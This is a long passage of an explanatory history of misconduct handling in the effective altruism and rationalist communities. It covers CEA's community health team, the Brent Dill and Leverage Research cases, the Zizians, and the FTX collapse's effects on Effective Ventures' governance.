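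Some universities allow staff to break a confidence for the good of the community. Wise rejects that policy. She expects that breaking a confidence might let the team act on one case but would lose it many future reports, because the reporter and everyone they talked to would be less willing to come forward. This is a sound reason for keeping promises already made, but a weaker one for imposing a long exclusion based on a single account that the accused has never heard, since the team can keep a secret without acting on it. The case for restricting Steve is stronger because several people independently described similar behaviour.

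Outsiders could check the team's judgement without learning anyone's identity. The team tried this in 2023, while reviewing its methods after complaints about how it had responded to reports concerning Owen Cotton-Barratt (covered in a later section). It wrote up anonymised versions of past cases and asked people outside the team how they would have handled them. If it did this regularly, it could assure the public that someone independent had seen the reasons for a ban, even if Steve could never see them.

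### Objections to a central team

The complaint about independence has become more pressing since readers raised it in 2023. Leaving CEA would have given the team what its update called "a useful kind of independence", but would have made coordination somewhat harder. One commenter was especially worried about staff who also advised EA Funds. The commenter argued that a socially awkward person might unknowingly make someone uncomfortable at an event, and that this might then count against an unrelated grant application. The team hears mostly bad things about people, so its impressions may be harsher than they deserve. The commenter thought staff should give up the advisory roles. Low still advises EA Funds, which has since become part of CEA.

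Wise's list provides some evidence for the team's defence. Three of its entries involve funders, and in two of them the team's inquiries probably helped the person concerned. One funder had heard vague reports of misconduct by somebody in its field; Wise traced the source and found something less serious. Another was considering a project involving someone who had publicly admitted to significant lying during a mental health episode. Wise spoke to that person and later to their manager, and told the funder that her concerns were resolved. Rumours reach funders whether or not a complaints team exists, and an applicant is better off if somebody checks them. The danger is that an adviser passes on an impression that the applicant has had no chance to answer.

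Some people fear that the team will use a report against the person who makes it. Wise wrote in a 2021 email that funders asked for her impressions of people, so it was hard to keep complaints made to CEA separate from what funders heard. When somebody later quoted this in public, she replied that she did not remember ever mixing the two and should develop a clearer policy. Under the policy in the current FAQ, if someone tells the team something unflattering about themselves and nobody else has reported it, the team will not by default use it against them. In the FAQ's invented example, Ben confesses to lying on a grant application, and the team only talks to him. If a coworker then reports the same lie, the team feels freer to keep him out of conferences.

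The protection has limits. Ben applied to a funder other than CEA, the team's employer, and the exceptions for matters involving CEA are wider now that it runs EA Funds. The team may also disclose that someone gave it deliberately false information or threatened its staff. In the case of the unfounded accusation, Wise thought the accuser was, if anything, more in the wrong, but took no action because the accuser did not seem to be involved in EA. An accuser inside the community might have faced some response. Such a response is defensible when an accusation is malicious, but the possibility of one gives an honest reporter with a weak case reason to worry.

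Harsher claims circulate without details. A commenter on the favourable account from 2024 alleged that the team "blacklists" people from funding, conferences and jobs, and that many whose lives it had damaged were too afraid to speak. The account's author replied that people who face consequences for bad behaviour seldom call them fair, and that such claims were hard to assess without more information. The author also thought that people with good experiences had reasons to stay silent. Both points are reasonable, and an outsider can't tell how common either experience is. The published cases show exclusions from events and advice to funders, but nothing like a general blacklist. However, these cases are the team's own summaries and cover a single year.

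Critics say the team punishes people without a trial, and the team mostly agrees that its process is no substitute for one. Wise wrote that a court would never judge Steve without letting him contest the evidence, and that ideally she would like to work that way too. But she argues that communities have always needed some way to handle cases in which the evidence can't be disclosed. A manager on the team has also said that it is not "the EA police". These replies are most convincing for mild and temporary measures. Missing a conference is a small loss for someone with an established career, but a newcomer looking for a first job or grant may lose the main way of meeting employers and funders.

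A critic in the rationalist community draws the opposite lesson from the team's informality, and has told at least five self-described victims to avoid every formal community process, especially this team. The critic assumed that most of the team's staff meant well, but argued that official bodies for settling disputes tend to be controlled by bad actors or people aligned with power and money. Anyone who follows this advice can still go to the police, a lawyer or friends, but the team will have no record of their report if someone else complains about the same person.

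## Leverage Research, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Zizians

Some rationalists who distrust formal complaint processes point to a panel that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) appointed in 2017. CFAR is a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. Its history overlaps with those of two smaller groups, Leverage Research and the Zizians. Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage, taught at CFAR as a guest between 2012 and 2014. Many of his staff lived together and experimented on their own minds. Ziz LaSota, around whom the Zizians later formed, attended a CFAR workshop in 2016.

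### Brent Dill and the disputes panel

Brent Dill moved into a rationalist group house in Berkeley in 2014 and helped organise community events, including a solstice celebration. He attended two CFAR workshops and worked or volunteered at three other programmes. In a 2019 account of its mistakes, CFAR wrote that some of its staff became his friends, and that many of them sometimes found his behaviour manipulative or unethical. They kept him away from several events, but decided each case ad hoc. Nobody searched online for his past writing, which might have revealed that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

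In 2017 Dill helped at ESPR, a programme for high-school students that CFAR helped run. He invited a student under 18 to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert, after persuading a CFAR employee to ask the camp director for permission. By the time other staff stepped in, the student had decided not to go. The student does not feel harmed. CFAR stopped inviting Dill to youth programmes but still let him attend other events, which it later called a mistake.

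In January 2018 a former partner of Dill's took allegations of abuse to CFAR's Alumni Community Disputes Council. This panel of three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, advised CFAR on who could attend its events. In April it recommended against banning Dill, and CFAR's leaders agreed. They didn't know that anyone had alleged abuse, because the panel had left the allegations out of its report to protect privacy. The report mostly repeated Dill's own stories about himself and, in CFAR's words, "largely read like a pro-Brent press release".

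In this case, confidentiality kept information from the decision-makers, as it usually does from the accused. They had a recommendation but no way to check it. CFAR thought the decision-makers should have noticed how one-sided the report was. It also feared that the outcome had made Dill more dangerous, because people could now believe that an impartial panel had investigated him and found nothing.

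In September 2018, three Medium posts detailed allegations against Dill. The panel defended itself in an email to some people in the community. According to CFAR's apology that month, the email revealed the accuser's name, treated advice about event access as a verdict on Dill, and wrongly claimed that the posts contained nothing new. CFAR disbanded the panel and provisionally barred Dill, describing the ban as a precaution it would take in response to any allegation of this kind, proven or not.

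CFAR made the ban permanent in November, after hearing more people's experiences and re-examining its own dealings with him. It said it believed he had committed sexual abuse and widespread manipulation. According to the 2019 account, CFAR also found it credible that he had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two partners. These are CFAR's own conclusions, not a court's, and it did not publish the evidence behind them.

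Most of what the first Medium post described had been in the original complaint. The other two posts contained new information and prompted many more people to come forward. The panel could have found some of this in the spring, but it had no policy on when to contact an accused person's other former partners. CFAR blamed itself for not making sure that the panel's volunteers studied how to investigate abuse. It also admitted that it had spent little time vetting guests and volunteers, and that it had underestimated the value of procedures designed to work even when someone is manipulating the people who run them. This last point matters most, because several staff felt that Dill had talked them out of their own unease, and a rule requiring reference checks would have applied regardless of how they felt about him.

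CFAR knew of no serious harm from his contact with its programmes, but many people told it they had met him at a CFAR event or had trusted him more because they saw him there.

Dill has said little in public. When LessWrong banned his account in December 2019, the moderator who announced the ban wrote in *ialdabaoth is banned* that, as far as he knew, Dill had claimed neither guilt nor innocence. The fullest defence is *Brent Dill*, by a pseudonymous supporter who works with him (Defender, 2026). Defender says that Dill "didn't do anything wrong", then concedes that he obviously did something wrong, and says that people close to the matter accept Dill's version of events. Defender does not set out that version, saying that it involves private information about public figures, so readers have no rival account to compare with the allegations.

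### Why nobody published a finding

Several groups besides CFAR investigated Dill, and most decided to exclude him. As far as the LessWrong moderator knew, none of them published its findings, mainly for fear of legal liability. Judges and jurors are immune from libel suits over their verdicts, but volunteers on a community panel are not. The community also hadn't given anyone a clear mandate to decide the case, so several groups did so separately, with varying cooperation from the people involved.

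The moderators had not investigated the sexual allegations either. They based the ban on Dill's manipulative style of argument, which they said was reason enough by itself. Some users doubted that LessWrong would have banned someone who wrote the same things but faced no accusations. Another member of the team conceded that it probably wouldn't have, and that it probably wouldn't have banned Dill over the accusations alone if everyone had been happy with how he argued. That explanation is more believable than the official one. The moderators could judge Dill's arguments but not the alleged assaults, so they gave his arguments as the reason.

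The essay *Community misconduct disputes are not about facts* argues that people in such disputes rarely disagree about what happened. Instead, they judge the character of the accused and the accuser, and use that to decide how much the accusation matters. This describes the panel's report on Dill well, but it fits the events of that September less well, because opinion turned only after the details came out. One LessWrong user compared the posts to witness testimony in court. The moderator replied that the posts themselves had not moved him much, but that they had started private conversations that did. Publishing the allegations helped either way, including for people far from Berkeley. An organiser in Berlin said that without the links in that discussion, he would have had little information about Dill if Dill had turned up there.

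### Leverage Research

Anders founded Leverage in 2011 on the theory that the world's hardest problems persist because people understand too little about human behaviour. Professional fact-checkers reviewed Laurenson's detailed history, *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0*. Laurenson knew several employees socially and discloses that one of the main sources is a close friend.

Leverage had close ties to EA in its early years. In 2013 it organised the first EA community conference, a forerunner of today's EA Global, and held it in the Oakland house where its staff lived and worked. The guests included Holden Karnofsky and the investor Peter Thiel, an early funder of Leverage. A CEA employee moved into Leverage's next building in 2014 and later joined its staff. Relations then cooled. Some people in EA believed that Leverage was poaching donors, and Anders has said that other organisations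 largely shut it out of joint projects.

Almost everyone at Leverage spent hours examining their own minds with techniques Anders had developed, sometimes mixed with meditation and ideas from popular therapy. Few had any professional training in psychology. The staff handbook warned recruits that the techniques appeared to cause side effects, including shaking, severe depression and paranoia. James Dama, a physicist who moved into the building in 2017, sometimes heard screams and hysterical crying through the walls. Colleagues assured him this was a standard outcome of the psychology programme. He had come to work in a start-up incubator, but it soon collapsed and he moved to the psychology programme full time.

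Zoe Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage Research, published a long essay about her time there in October 2021. In the passages Laurenson quotes, Curzi wrote that she had lived in fear of "mental invasion", and that for months she had prayed for hours most nights to rid herself of "demons" she felt she had picked up from colleagues. The word seems to have meant a harmful influence that could pass from one mind to another. She wrote that this was as insane as it sounded, but that the effects on her had been real. She also reported many symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder and many items from a list of the after-effects of leaving a cult.

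In his reply to Curzi, Anders called her essay "basically honest" and wrote that something really bad had clearly happened to her and that it was in some way his fault. He blamed arrogance, especially his own. He wrote that Leverage had dismissed useful advice from conventional sources and that "blocking out society made room for extreme and harmful narratives". He also said it was terrible that she had felt those narratives compromise her funding, her ability to rest or take time off, and her choice of how to treat her own mind. By this account, the people at Leverage who controlled some of her money and time, as an ordinary employer does, also influenced how she understood her own thoughts.

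Leverage offered to pay for therapy for anyone who had worked in its network of organisations, and named four intermediaries for people who did not want to approach it directly. It then ran its own inquiry and published the results in April 2022. It estimated that roughly three to five out of about 45 people had had very negative experiences, and attributed much of the trouble to the project's structure. But people with largely negative experiences had declined to talk to the investigators. Former employees who believe an organisation harmed them have reason not to confide in its inquiry, so the true number may well be higher. More of them might have talked to an outside law firm.

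### What former staff dispute

The sharpest factual dispute is about consent. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from September 2021, said that paid staff were expected to undergo sessions with a supervising "trainer". Leverage replied that nobody had ever had to take part to get or keep a job. A critic answered that individual trainers had still created a strong expectation. Both accounts could be true, because a new employee who lives in the building and wants to impress the trainer may see no real way to decline a session that is officially voluntary.

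Leverage's secrecy is also in dispute. From 2012 to 2016, staff needed permission to publish anything long online. Leverage says it approved most requests, relaxed the rule in 2016, and wanted only to prevent people from misusing its research. When the project broke up in 2019, departing staff were asked to sign an information-sharing agreement that included a promise to be generally positive about one another. Curzi wrote that Anders asked her to sign at least three times and told her she was the only person who hadn't. The agreement resembles the non-disparagement terms that AI companies have used, though former colleagues enforced it mostly through social pressure.

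In the discussion *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had spent about two months at Leverage in 2014 supported much of Curzi’s account. He remembered people who worked around 80 hours a week and believed that they could change human nature almost at will. He had not come across any talk of demons or any non-disclosure agreement, which suggests that the worst came later. He also said it was hard to criticise Leverage anonymously. Soon after he first commented under his own name, he received an email saying that Anders had speculated, correctly, that he had written a critical post in 2018.

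Other former staff remember Leverage fondly. One wrote anonymously that the critics' picture did not match their experience at all. Cathleen, its former head of operations, defended it as an unorthodox research programme that had made discoveries about the mind. Kaufman (2022), in *Research Deprioritizing External Communication*, read Leverage's published research and found nothing to support that claim. He thinks that the group stopped seeking outside criticism after a poor reception for its early theory, and then could no longer tell whether its ideas were good. Anders disagreed, and the two made a bet. Kaufman will give $100 to a charity of Anders's choice if a paper based mainly on Leverage's old research has 100 citations from outsiders by October 2032; otherwise, Anders will pay.

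### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Curzi's essay prompted Jessica Taylor to write about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation in Berkeley where she had been a researcher. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she compared her experience with Curzi's point by point. She described a psychotic episode in 2017, and a workplace where people feared that AI would soon destroy the world and kept much of their research secret. She began with things she had liked, and said the unusual ideology had not troubled her at the time. She was willing to accept that a rare kind of research could have an enormous effect if good reasoning implied it.

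Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, replied that Taylor had left out the real cause of her breakdown, which he attributed to the influence of a man prominent in her social circle, not to MIRI or CFAR. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called the omission serious enough to be misleading. Readers largely agreed with Alexander. Taylor's post had reached a score of over 200, but it had fallen to 61 by the time she published her follow-up that December, while Alexander's comment stood at 382. She answered him at length in the follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, whose title refers to ideas that are dangerous to the people whose job is to think about them.

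Votes on a website can't establish what caused someone's psychosis, and neither can the patient or a blogger who did not treat her. The two explanations are also less opposed than they seemed in the argument. Colleagues, housemates and friends came from the same few hundred people, so somebody could befriend a persuasive amateur psychologist through a job at MIRI, even though no manager was responsible for the friendship.

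Bloomberg later described the same circle in an article quoted in *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*. At house parties, people "debugged" one another with confrontational questioning meant to make their thinking more rational. Some took psychedelics in the hope of "jailbreaking" their minds. Several people around Taylor had similar psychotic episodes, and two died by suicide, in 2018 and 2021. The article does not establish that these practices caused the episodes or deaths, and a scene that welcomes intense people with unusual ideas may also attract some who are already at risk.

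### How high-pressure groups work

The accounts of Leverage and of Taylor's circle describe much the same process, which begins with a mission so important that ordinary sacrifices seem trivial. Qiaochu Yuan, a former rationalist, told Bloomberg that people around Taylor felt "cosmically significant". To people who believe that only a few dozen of them can save the world, exhaustion seems acceptable, secrecy seems sensible and quitting seems close to desertion.

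Shared housing also makes it harder to leave. Amber Dawn saw the same drawback in EA's mixing of work and private life. Cathleen defended Leverage but wrote that its break-up was terrible for some people because they had relied on it for their friends, livelihood and romantic prospects.

Amateur psychological work weakens the doubts that might otherwise make somebody leave. A colleague who runs such sessions learns a person's fears and can treat an objection as another symptom to work on. Leverage had told recruits to expect paranoia and depression, so a trainer who saw either could take it as a sign that the method was working rather than as a warning. According to CFAR, Dill did something similar without a formal programme when he tried to get staff to ignore their instinctive reactions to him.

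The remaining condition is that nobody outside can intervene. A licensed therapist generally may not treat an employee or a housemate, and answers to a licensing board. Leverage's trainers had no such rules or overseer. Leverage has admitted that it paid little attention to professional norms before 2019. It had a harassment policy and a complaints procedure but no policy on relationships at work. It confirmed that Anders had had three long-term relationships, which it described as consensual, with women employed there or at affiliated organisations. An employee with a complaint about him would have had few people to turn to who did not depend on him.

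There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this explanation. Start-ups, monasteries and polar research stations also combine an absorbing mission with shared living, and most people in them are not harmed. One participant in the Leverage discussion thought that EA and rationalist groups were generally healthier than intense religious or political ones. The accounts are also not fully independent. Taylor wrote that Curzi's essay had helped prompt her memory, and people who recall events with another story in mind tend to notice what matches.

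Outsiders also contributed to Leverage's isolation. People associated with it reported ostracism and bullying, and one person had heard of people being shouted at for saying at a conference that they worked there. Such treatment gives staff another reason to spend their time only with each other, and it confirms what a suspicious leader may already be telling them about outsiders.

The lack of outside checks is the best-supported part of the explanation, because people on opposite sides agree about it. Anders said that Leverage had blocked out society, Kaufman reached much the same view from its research, and CFAR admitted that its safeguards had depended on the judgement of people Dill was trying to influence. It is also the easiest part to change, because an organisation can pay for independent therapists and give staff someone outside to complain to without giving up its mission or its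 shared house.

### The Zizians

LaSota moved to the Bay Area to work on AI safety and attended CFAR's Workshop on AI Safety Strategy in 2016. *Net Negative*, a post on LaSota's blog, recounts distressing conversations there from what it calls "old frayed" memories. In EA jargon, a person is net negative if their work does more harm than good, a frightening thing to believe about oneself in a community devoted to saving the world. LaSota later developed beliefs that combined militant veganism with a theory that the two halves of the brain can be separate people. A few others adopted versions of these ideas, and some of them lived together, at one time on boats.

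The group came to see CFAR and MIRI as corrupt and accused them of covering up misconduct. No public inquiry has upheld that accusation. By LaSota's account, several rationalist platforms responded to such accusations with bans. In November 2019 LaSota and three others, wearing masks and robes, blocked the way into a retreat centre in Sonoma County, California, where CFAR was holding an alumni reunion. Sheriff's deputies arrested all four. The protesters said they had been peaceful, and later sued over their treatment in custody. Rationalists circulated warnings about the group, and an anonymous website popularised the name "Zizians", which people close to LaSota have not generally used for themselves.

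Six people died between November 2022 and January 2025 in events that the authorities or the press have linked to the Zizians. By February 2026, seven people faced charges in California, Vermont and Maryland.

| Where and when | What happened | Charges by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Curtis Lind, a landlord, suffered stab wounds and shot dead Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters | Two people charged with the attempted murder of Lind and with murder over Borhanian's death |
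| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, around New Year 2023 | Someone shot dead Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of an associate of LaSota | Nobody charged with the killings |
| Vallejo, January 2025 | Someone stabbed Lind to death before he could testify about the 2022 attack | One person charged with murder |
| Coventry, Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a passenger in a car that agents had stopped, died in a shootout | One person charged with murder in federal court, where prosecutors sought the death penalty |
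| Frostburg, Maryland, February 2025 | Police arrested LaSota and two others | All three charged with trespassing and weapons offences, among others; LaSota also faced a federal firearms charge |

These charges are allegations, and the Vermont defendant and LaSota have pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors had not charged LaSota with killing anyone. It is also unclear to what extent the seven formed a single group under one leader. A former associate, who has had no contact with LaSota since March 2022, writes in *(Re)introduction of a rationalist dragon, and clarifications on Ziz’s character* that most of the people in the news were strangers who seemed to have joined later.

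### What exclusion achieved

The bans probably protected people at rationalist events. CFAR had good reason to keep out anyone who had blockaded its reunion, and public warnings let a newcomer who met LaSota look up what had happened. The case met both conditions Kaufman identified for a community to shut someone out, since the misbehaviour was plain and the accusations were detailed and public.

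But a ban only covers places the community controls. Lind was a landlord, Maland was a federal agent and the Zajkos lived in Pennsylvania. None of them was likely to see a warning on a rationalist website, and no conference organiser could have protected them. If the former associate is right, the group also found new members after the community had broken with it.

Exclusion may have made the group more extreme by cutting its members off from friends who might have argued with them. This is hard to test because the group was withdrawing anyway, and by 2019 it regarded much of the community as an enemy. CFAR could not reasonably have kept inviting people it considered dangerous just so that someone would disagree with them. A better option is to keep the ban and let individual friends stay in touch if they can do so safely.

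Greater powers would not necessarily have been enough. Police arrested LaSota in 2019. LaSota's family later published an obituary after a report of a drowning in San Francisco Bay, but police arrested LaSota again in Pennsylvania in January 2023, on minor charges. LaSota was released on bail and then failed to appear in court. The police and the courts lost track of LaSota, and a workshop organiser could not have done much better. Organisers could still report threats to the police and tell them what they knew, which is more useful than another ban once violence seems possible.

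Exclusion worked against Dill in the circles that had read the posts about him, but he has since found a new circle. Defender describes testing him in person and being "honored and excited to work with him". The new circle's members are entitled to decide about him for themselves, but they have to do so without the findings that the earlier panels kept private.

Communities also need a way for people to come back from a group like LaSota's. The former associate said they had felt ineffective from 2018 to 2022 and had been slow to recover socially, but had recently begun to join rationalist discussions again and hoped to return more fully. If a community bars everyone who was ever close to a dangerous group, people still in that group have one less reason to leave. Organisers can check what a particular person did, and may reasonably ask them to wait some time before returning, without treating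 the association alone as an offence.

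## FTX and the board of Effective Ventures

Staff at Leverage had almost nobody outside the organisation to appeal to. A registered charity, by contrast, has trustees with legal duties and a regulator that can enforce them. EV had both in November 2022, when one of its major donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt. But two of the five trustees of EV's UK charity also had roles in FTX's philanthropy.

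Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was one of EA's best-known supporters. Before FTX collapsed, the FTX Foundation gave large sums to EA and AI-safety projects, many of them through its Future Fund. FTX had secretly passed billions of dollars of its customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also controlled. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

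### Two charities and a dozen projects

EV began in 2011 as an umbrella for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on their careers. By November 2022 it housed about a dozen projects, including CEA, EA Funds, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, each project had its own leader and budget, but EV employed the staff, held the money and was legally responsible for it.

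Fiscal sponsorship let people start work without first setting up a charity, but it also exposed each project to the others' legal risks. If one project accepted a gift that turned out to be the proceeds of fraud, any claim for its return would fall on the charity that sponsored them all.

EV UK and EV US each had their own board. According to Effective Ventures' *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, neither entity had a chief executive before the collapse, and project leaders reported directly to the boards. A few part-time volunteers therefore had to supervise about a dozen organisations and make decisions normally left to an executive. The projects' combined budget exceeded $100 million, yet EV had only one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022.

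The finances were weak too. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, in effect using reserves that nobody had allocated to them. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* shows that EV UK filed its annual return for the year to June 2022 159 days late. Much of that delay fell after FTX's collapse, when the staff were overwhelmed.

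### A trustee with two loyalties

The two trustees with roles at FTX were Nick Beckstead, the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Trustees may hold positions elsewhere, but they must act only in the interests of the charity. The head of a foundation has a similar duty to the foundation, so holding both positions creates a conflict of loyalty. Such a conflict can exist even when the person gains nothing, so MacAskill's unpaid role also needed managing.

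Suppose Ruth is one of five trustees of a charity and also runs a foundation that gives it money. She should declare her position and salary at the foundation, any shares she owns in the donor's company, any gifts or hospitality, and any close relationships with people there. She should do this when she joins the board and whenever something changes, and repeat it at any meeting where it is relevant. Tom, a fellow trustee who advises the foundation unpaid, should make the same declaration.

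Whether Ruth needs to withdraw depends on the decision. She can stay for a discussion of the office lease. She should leave when the board considers whether to accept the foundation's grant, how closely to check the donor, or whether projects may spend money the foundation has promised but not yet paid. Abstaining from the vote is not enough, because colleagues may hesitate to question a donor's honesty in front of the person who runs his foundation. If the donor goes bankrupt, she should take no part in deciding whether to return the money.

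The annual budget is harder because most of it doesn't involve the foundation, but the total may depend on the foundation's grants. The board could decide without Ruth what to assume about those grants, then invite her back for the rest.

Recusal also has a drawback, because Ruth probably knows more about the donor than anyone else on the board, though her duty to the foundation may prevent her from sharing what she knows. The others can put factual questions to her in writing and then deliberate without her. They should not rely on her confidence in the donor instead of making their own checks, since her job gives her reasons to believe in him.

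If Ruth and Tom both withdraw, three trustees remain and two of them can carry a vote. If the charity's rules require three for a valid meeting, one trustee's illness stops the board from acting. EV UK came close to this. It excluded Beckstead and MacAskill from decisions about FTX, leaving Tasha McCauley, Claire Zabel and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Cotton-Barratt then resigned in early 2023 over his personal conduct, the subject of the next section, so only two of the original five could still take part in those decisions. The boards met twice a week for months, and much of their work concerned FTX, so a trustee who could not discuss it had little to contribute.

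A larger board would have coped better. A charity that expects the same conflict of interest to exclude several trustees can also appoint temporary ones with no ties to the donor, but it may struggle to find any during a crisis.

### Which charity received and repaid what

Published figures for the FTX money range from about £3 million to nearly $27 million. They cover different charities and, in one case, different years.

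| Amount | What it was |
|---|---|
| £3.3 million and $300,000 | FTX money that EV UK held in November 2022 |
| $4,246,503, or £3,340,021 in the accounts | EV UK's repayment |
| About $22.54 million | EV US's repayment |
| $26,786,503 | The two repayments together |
| About $2.7 million | Gifts to EV US in 2018 and 2019, which it did not have to repay |

The total comes from *EV updates*, a December 2023 statement by Effective Ventures, which described it as everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The smaller figure of $4.2 million comes from the regulator, which had looked only at EV UK. Habryka pointed out in *Habryka's quick takes*, an EA Forum thread, that the two figures seemed to conflict, and a reader confirmed that this was why they differed. The sterling figures also differ slightly, probably because the pound rose between November 2022 and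 the end of the accounting year.

EV US repaid the larger share under a settlement that FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge to approve in November 2023 (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). When a company fails, the people winding it up can often reclaim gifts it made while insolvent, even if the recipient did nothing wrong, because the money should have gone to creditors. One commenter in Habryka's thread suggested that EV US had no good defence for the 2022 gifts and returned them in full so that FTX would drop its claim to the earlier ones. The 2018 gifts would have been harder to recover because they were more than four years old when FTX went bankrupt.

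Most of the American money had been meant for CEA and Longview. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying for the settlement. EV did not name any donor, but said that all the money came either from FTX or from funds whose original donor supported this use. It also promised that new donations would not go towards the settlement, which mattered to anyone thinking of giving to CEA or EA Funds that winter.

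### The Charity Commission's inquiry

EV UK reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission on 19 November 2022, eight days after the filing. The regulator asked for more information, and on 2 December the trustees explained that those with actual or perceived conflicts of interest had become "non-participating". The Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December. In its announcement, *Regulator investigates charity linked to failed cryptocurrency platform*, it said that there was no sign of wrongdoing by the trustees at that point, but that the charity's assets might be at risk.

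The Charity Commission's inquiry examined the risk to the charity's money and whether the trustees were meeting their duty to protect it. It also examined how they governed the charity, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts. The Commission used its legal powers several times to obtain documents from the trustees and third parties. It published its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), on 22 May 2024.

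The Commission largely approved of what the trustees did after the collapse, concluding that they had acted "diligently and quickly". They had set the FTX money aside and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. This clearance protects an organisation from committing a money-laundering offence when it handles money that may be criminal. The trustees also took independent legal advice and cooperated fully. The Commission took no part in negotiating the settlement and learned of the decision afterwards.

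The Commission was more critical of the period before the collapse. The two trustees' roles at FTX had made it unclear whether they were acting for EV UK or the FTX Foundation at any given time. The charity's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but trustees and employees had received no formal training or guidance on recognising or raising them. Until October 2022, a month before FTX failed, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts. The Commission said this had exposed the charity to risk. It also found that EV UK had not followed its financial policies or reviewed them regularly as its income grew.

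However, the Commission found no evidence that any conflict of interest over FTX's grants had gone unmanaged, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. This finding deserves weight because the Commission could demand documents. But a charity that does not require trustees to declare their interests will have few records of how they dealt with conflicts, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be at a charity with a full register.

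On 3 January 2024 the Commission gave EV UK formal advice about its administration. The published report specifies only one subject of that advice, safeguarding. The charity's revised safeguarding policies generally met the Commission's guidance but could be more robust. The Commission also warned other charities that conflicts of interest are more likely when a board is small, when trustees are closely related, or when the charity deals with organisations in which its trustees have interests. It said charities should have a conflicts policy, follow its checklist and take professional advice where necessary.

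Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report and said that the inquiry had "found no wrongdoing", but this summary leaves out the Commission's criticisms. The Commission concluded that there had been weaknesses, which the trustees had tried to put right at the earliest opportunity. The inquiry covered only the charity that had received about a sixth of the 2022 money. It did not cover EV US, which the Commission does not regulate, or EA as a movement.

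### New trustees and controls

EV UK appointed Howie Lempel as interim chief executive in November 2022, and EV US appointed Zachary Robinson in January 2023. Both could make decisions that had previously waited for a board. The charities also hired more lawyers and experienced finance staff, and set rules to stop projects from spending money they did not have. EV made these changes on its own initiative, before the Commission gave its advice.

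By 2024 every trustee from the time of the collapse had left both boards, for reasons including exhaustion, recusals and disagreements with EA's leaders. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION*, EV UK's present board consists of Lincoln Quirk, appointed in May 2023, and Eli Rose and Patrick Gruban, who joined in early 2024. Candidates had to declare their conflicts of interest and any potential controversies. EV also checked their social media, consulted people who had worked with them, asked the Community Health team about them, and let its project leaders object.

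Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) describes the current rules on conflicts of interest. New trustees receive training, read the policy and sign a declaration of interests. The legal team keeps a register. Each board meeting opens with a request to disclose relevant conflicts, and written resolutions require the same disclosure. Under these rules, Ruth would have to disclose her foundation more than once before voting on its grant. Robinson wondered whether trustees had begun to recuse themselves too readily, so that the board lost useful advice. This is a real concern because there are only three trustees. Still, EV had too few rules in 2022, and too many recusals would have been safer.

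EV also began checking the background of anyone who gave or seemed likely to give more than $50,000, and it keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept. These checks would probably not have exposed FTX, because EV's software relies mainly on legal cases and published reports of misconduct, and there was little of either about Bankman-Fried before November 2022. Robinson thought that only an expert audit might have found the fraud, and a charity can hardly demand one from a donor. It can, however, limit how much it depends on any one donor and refuse to spend promised money before it arrives.

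Robinson concluded more broadly that EA organisations undervalue professional experience compared with intelligence and shared values. Others who knew EV's history were less sure. One had made a spreadsheet of EV's major problems and found that outside experts had done worse than EA staff about as often as they had done better. Another commenter pointed out that an expert who arrives mid-crisis has to work with decisions insiders have already made. The disagreement matters more for senior managers who must weigh one project's interests against another's than for finance and law, where even Robinson's critics would presumably want qualified professionals.

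### Breaking up Effective Ventures

In late 2023 the two boards decided to turn all the projects into independent organisations, which most of the projects wanted. Some projects depended on publicity and others avoided it, so a shared rule that suited one could harm another. Separation would also prevent a lawsuit against one project from threatening the rest, and give each project a board with time to supervise it.

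Giving What We Can left EV in August 2024 and GovAI left in November. Forethought, a research group, followed in February 2025 and 80,000 Hours in March. Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for teenagers, left in April. Separating the organisations took longer than EV had expected, and CEA was still part of EV in early 2026. Zach and Oscar explained that EV's structure needed a chief executive in each country, while an independent CEA would need only one.

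EV UK expects to close once its projects have left, although it has moved the likely date from 2025 to "2026 or beyond". In July 2026 the Charity Commission's *Charity overview EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION* still listed it as a registered charity with three trustees. Its income fell from £31.7 million to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025, mainly because many projects had left.

EV has also sold Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that it bought in April 2022 for conferences. Open Philanthropy had provided £17 million for the project and later withdrew its support. *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (Civil Society, 2026) gives the sale price as £5.95 million. FTX did not fund the house, but the episode is further evidence that EV's commitments had quickly outgrown its controls.

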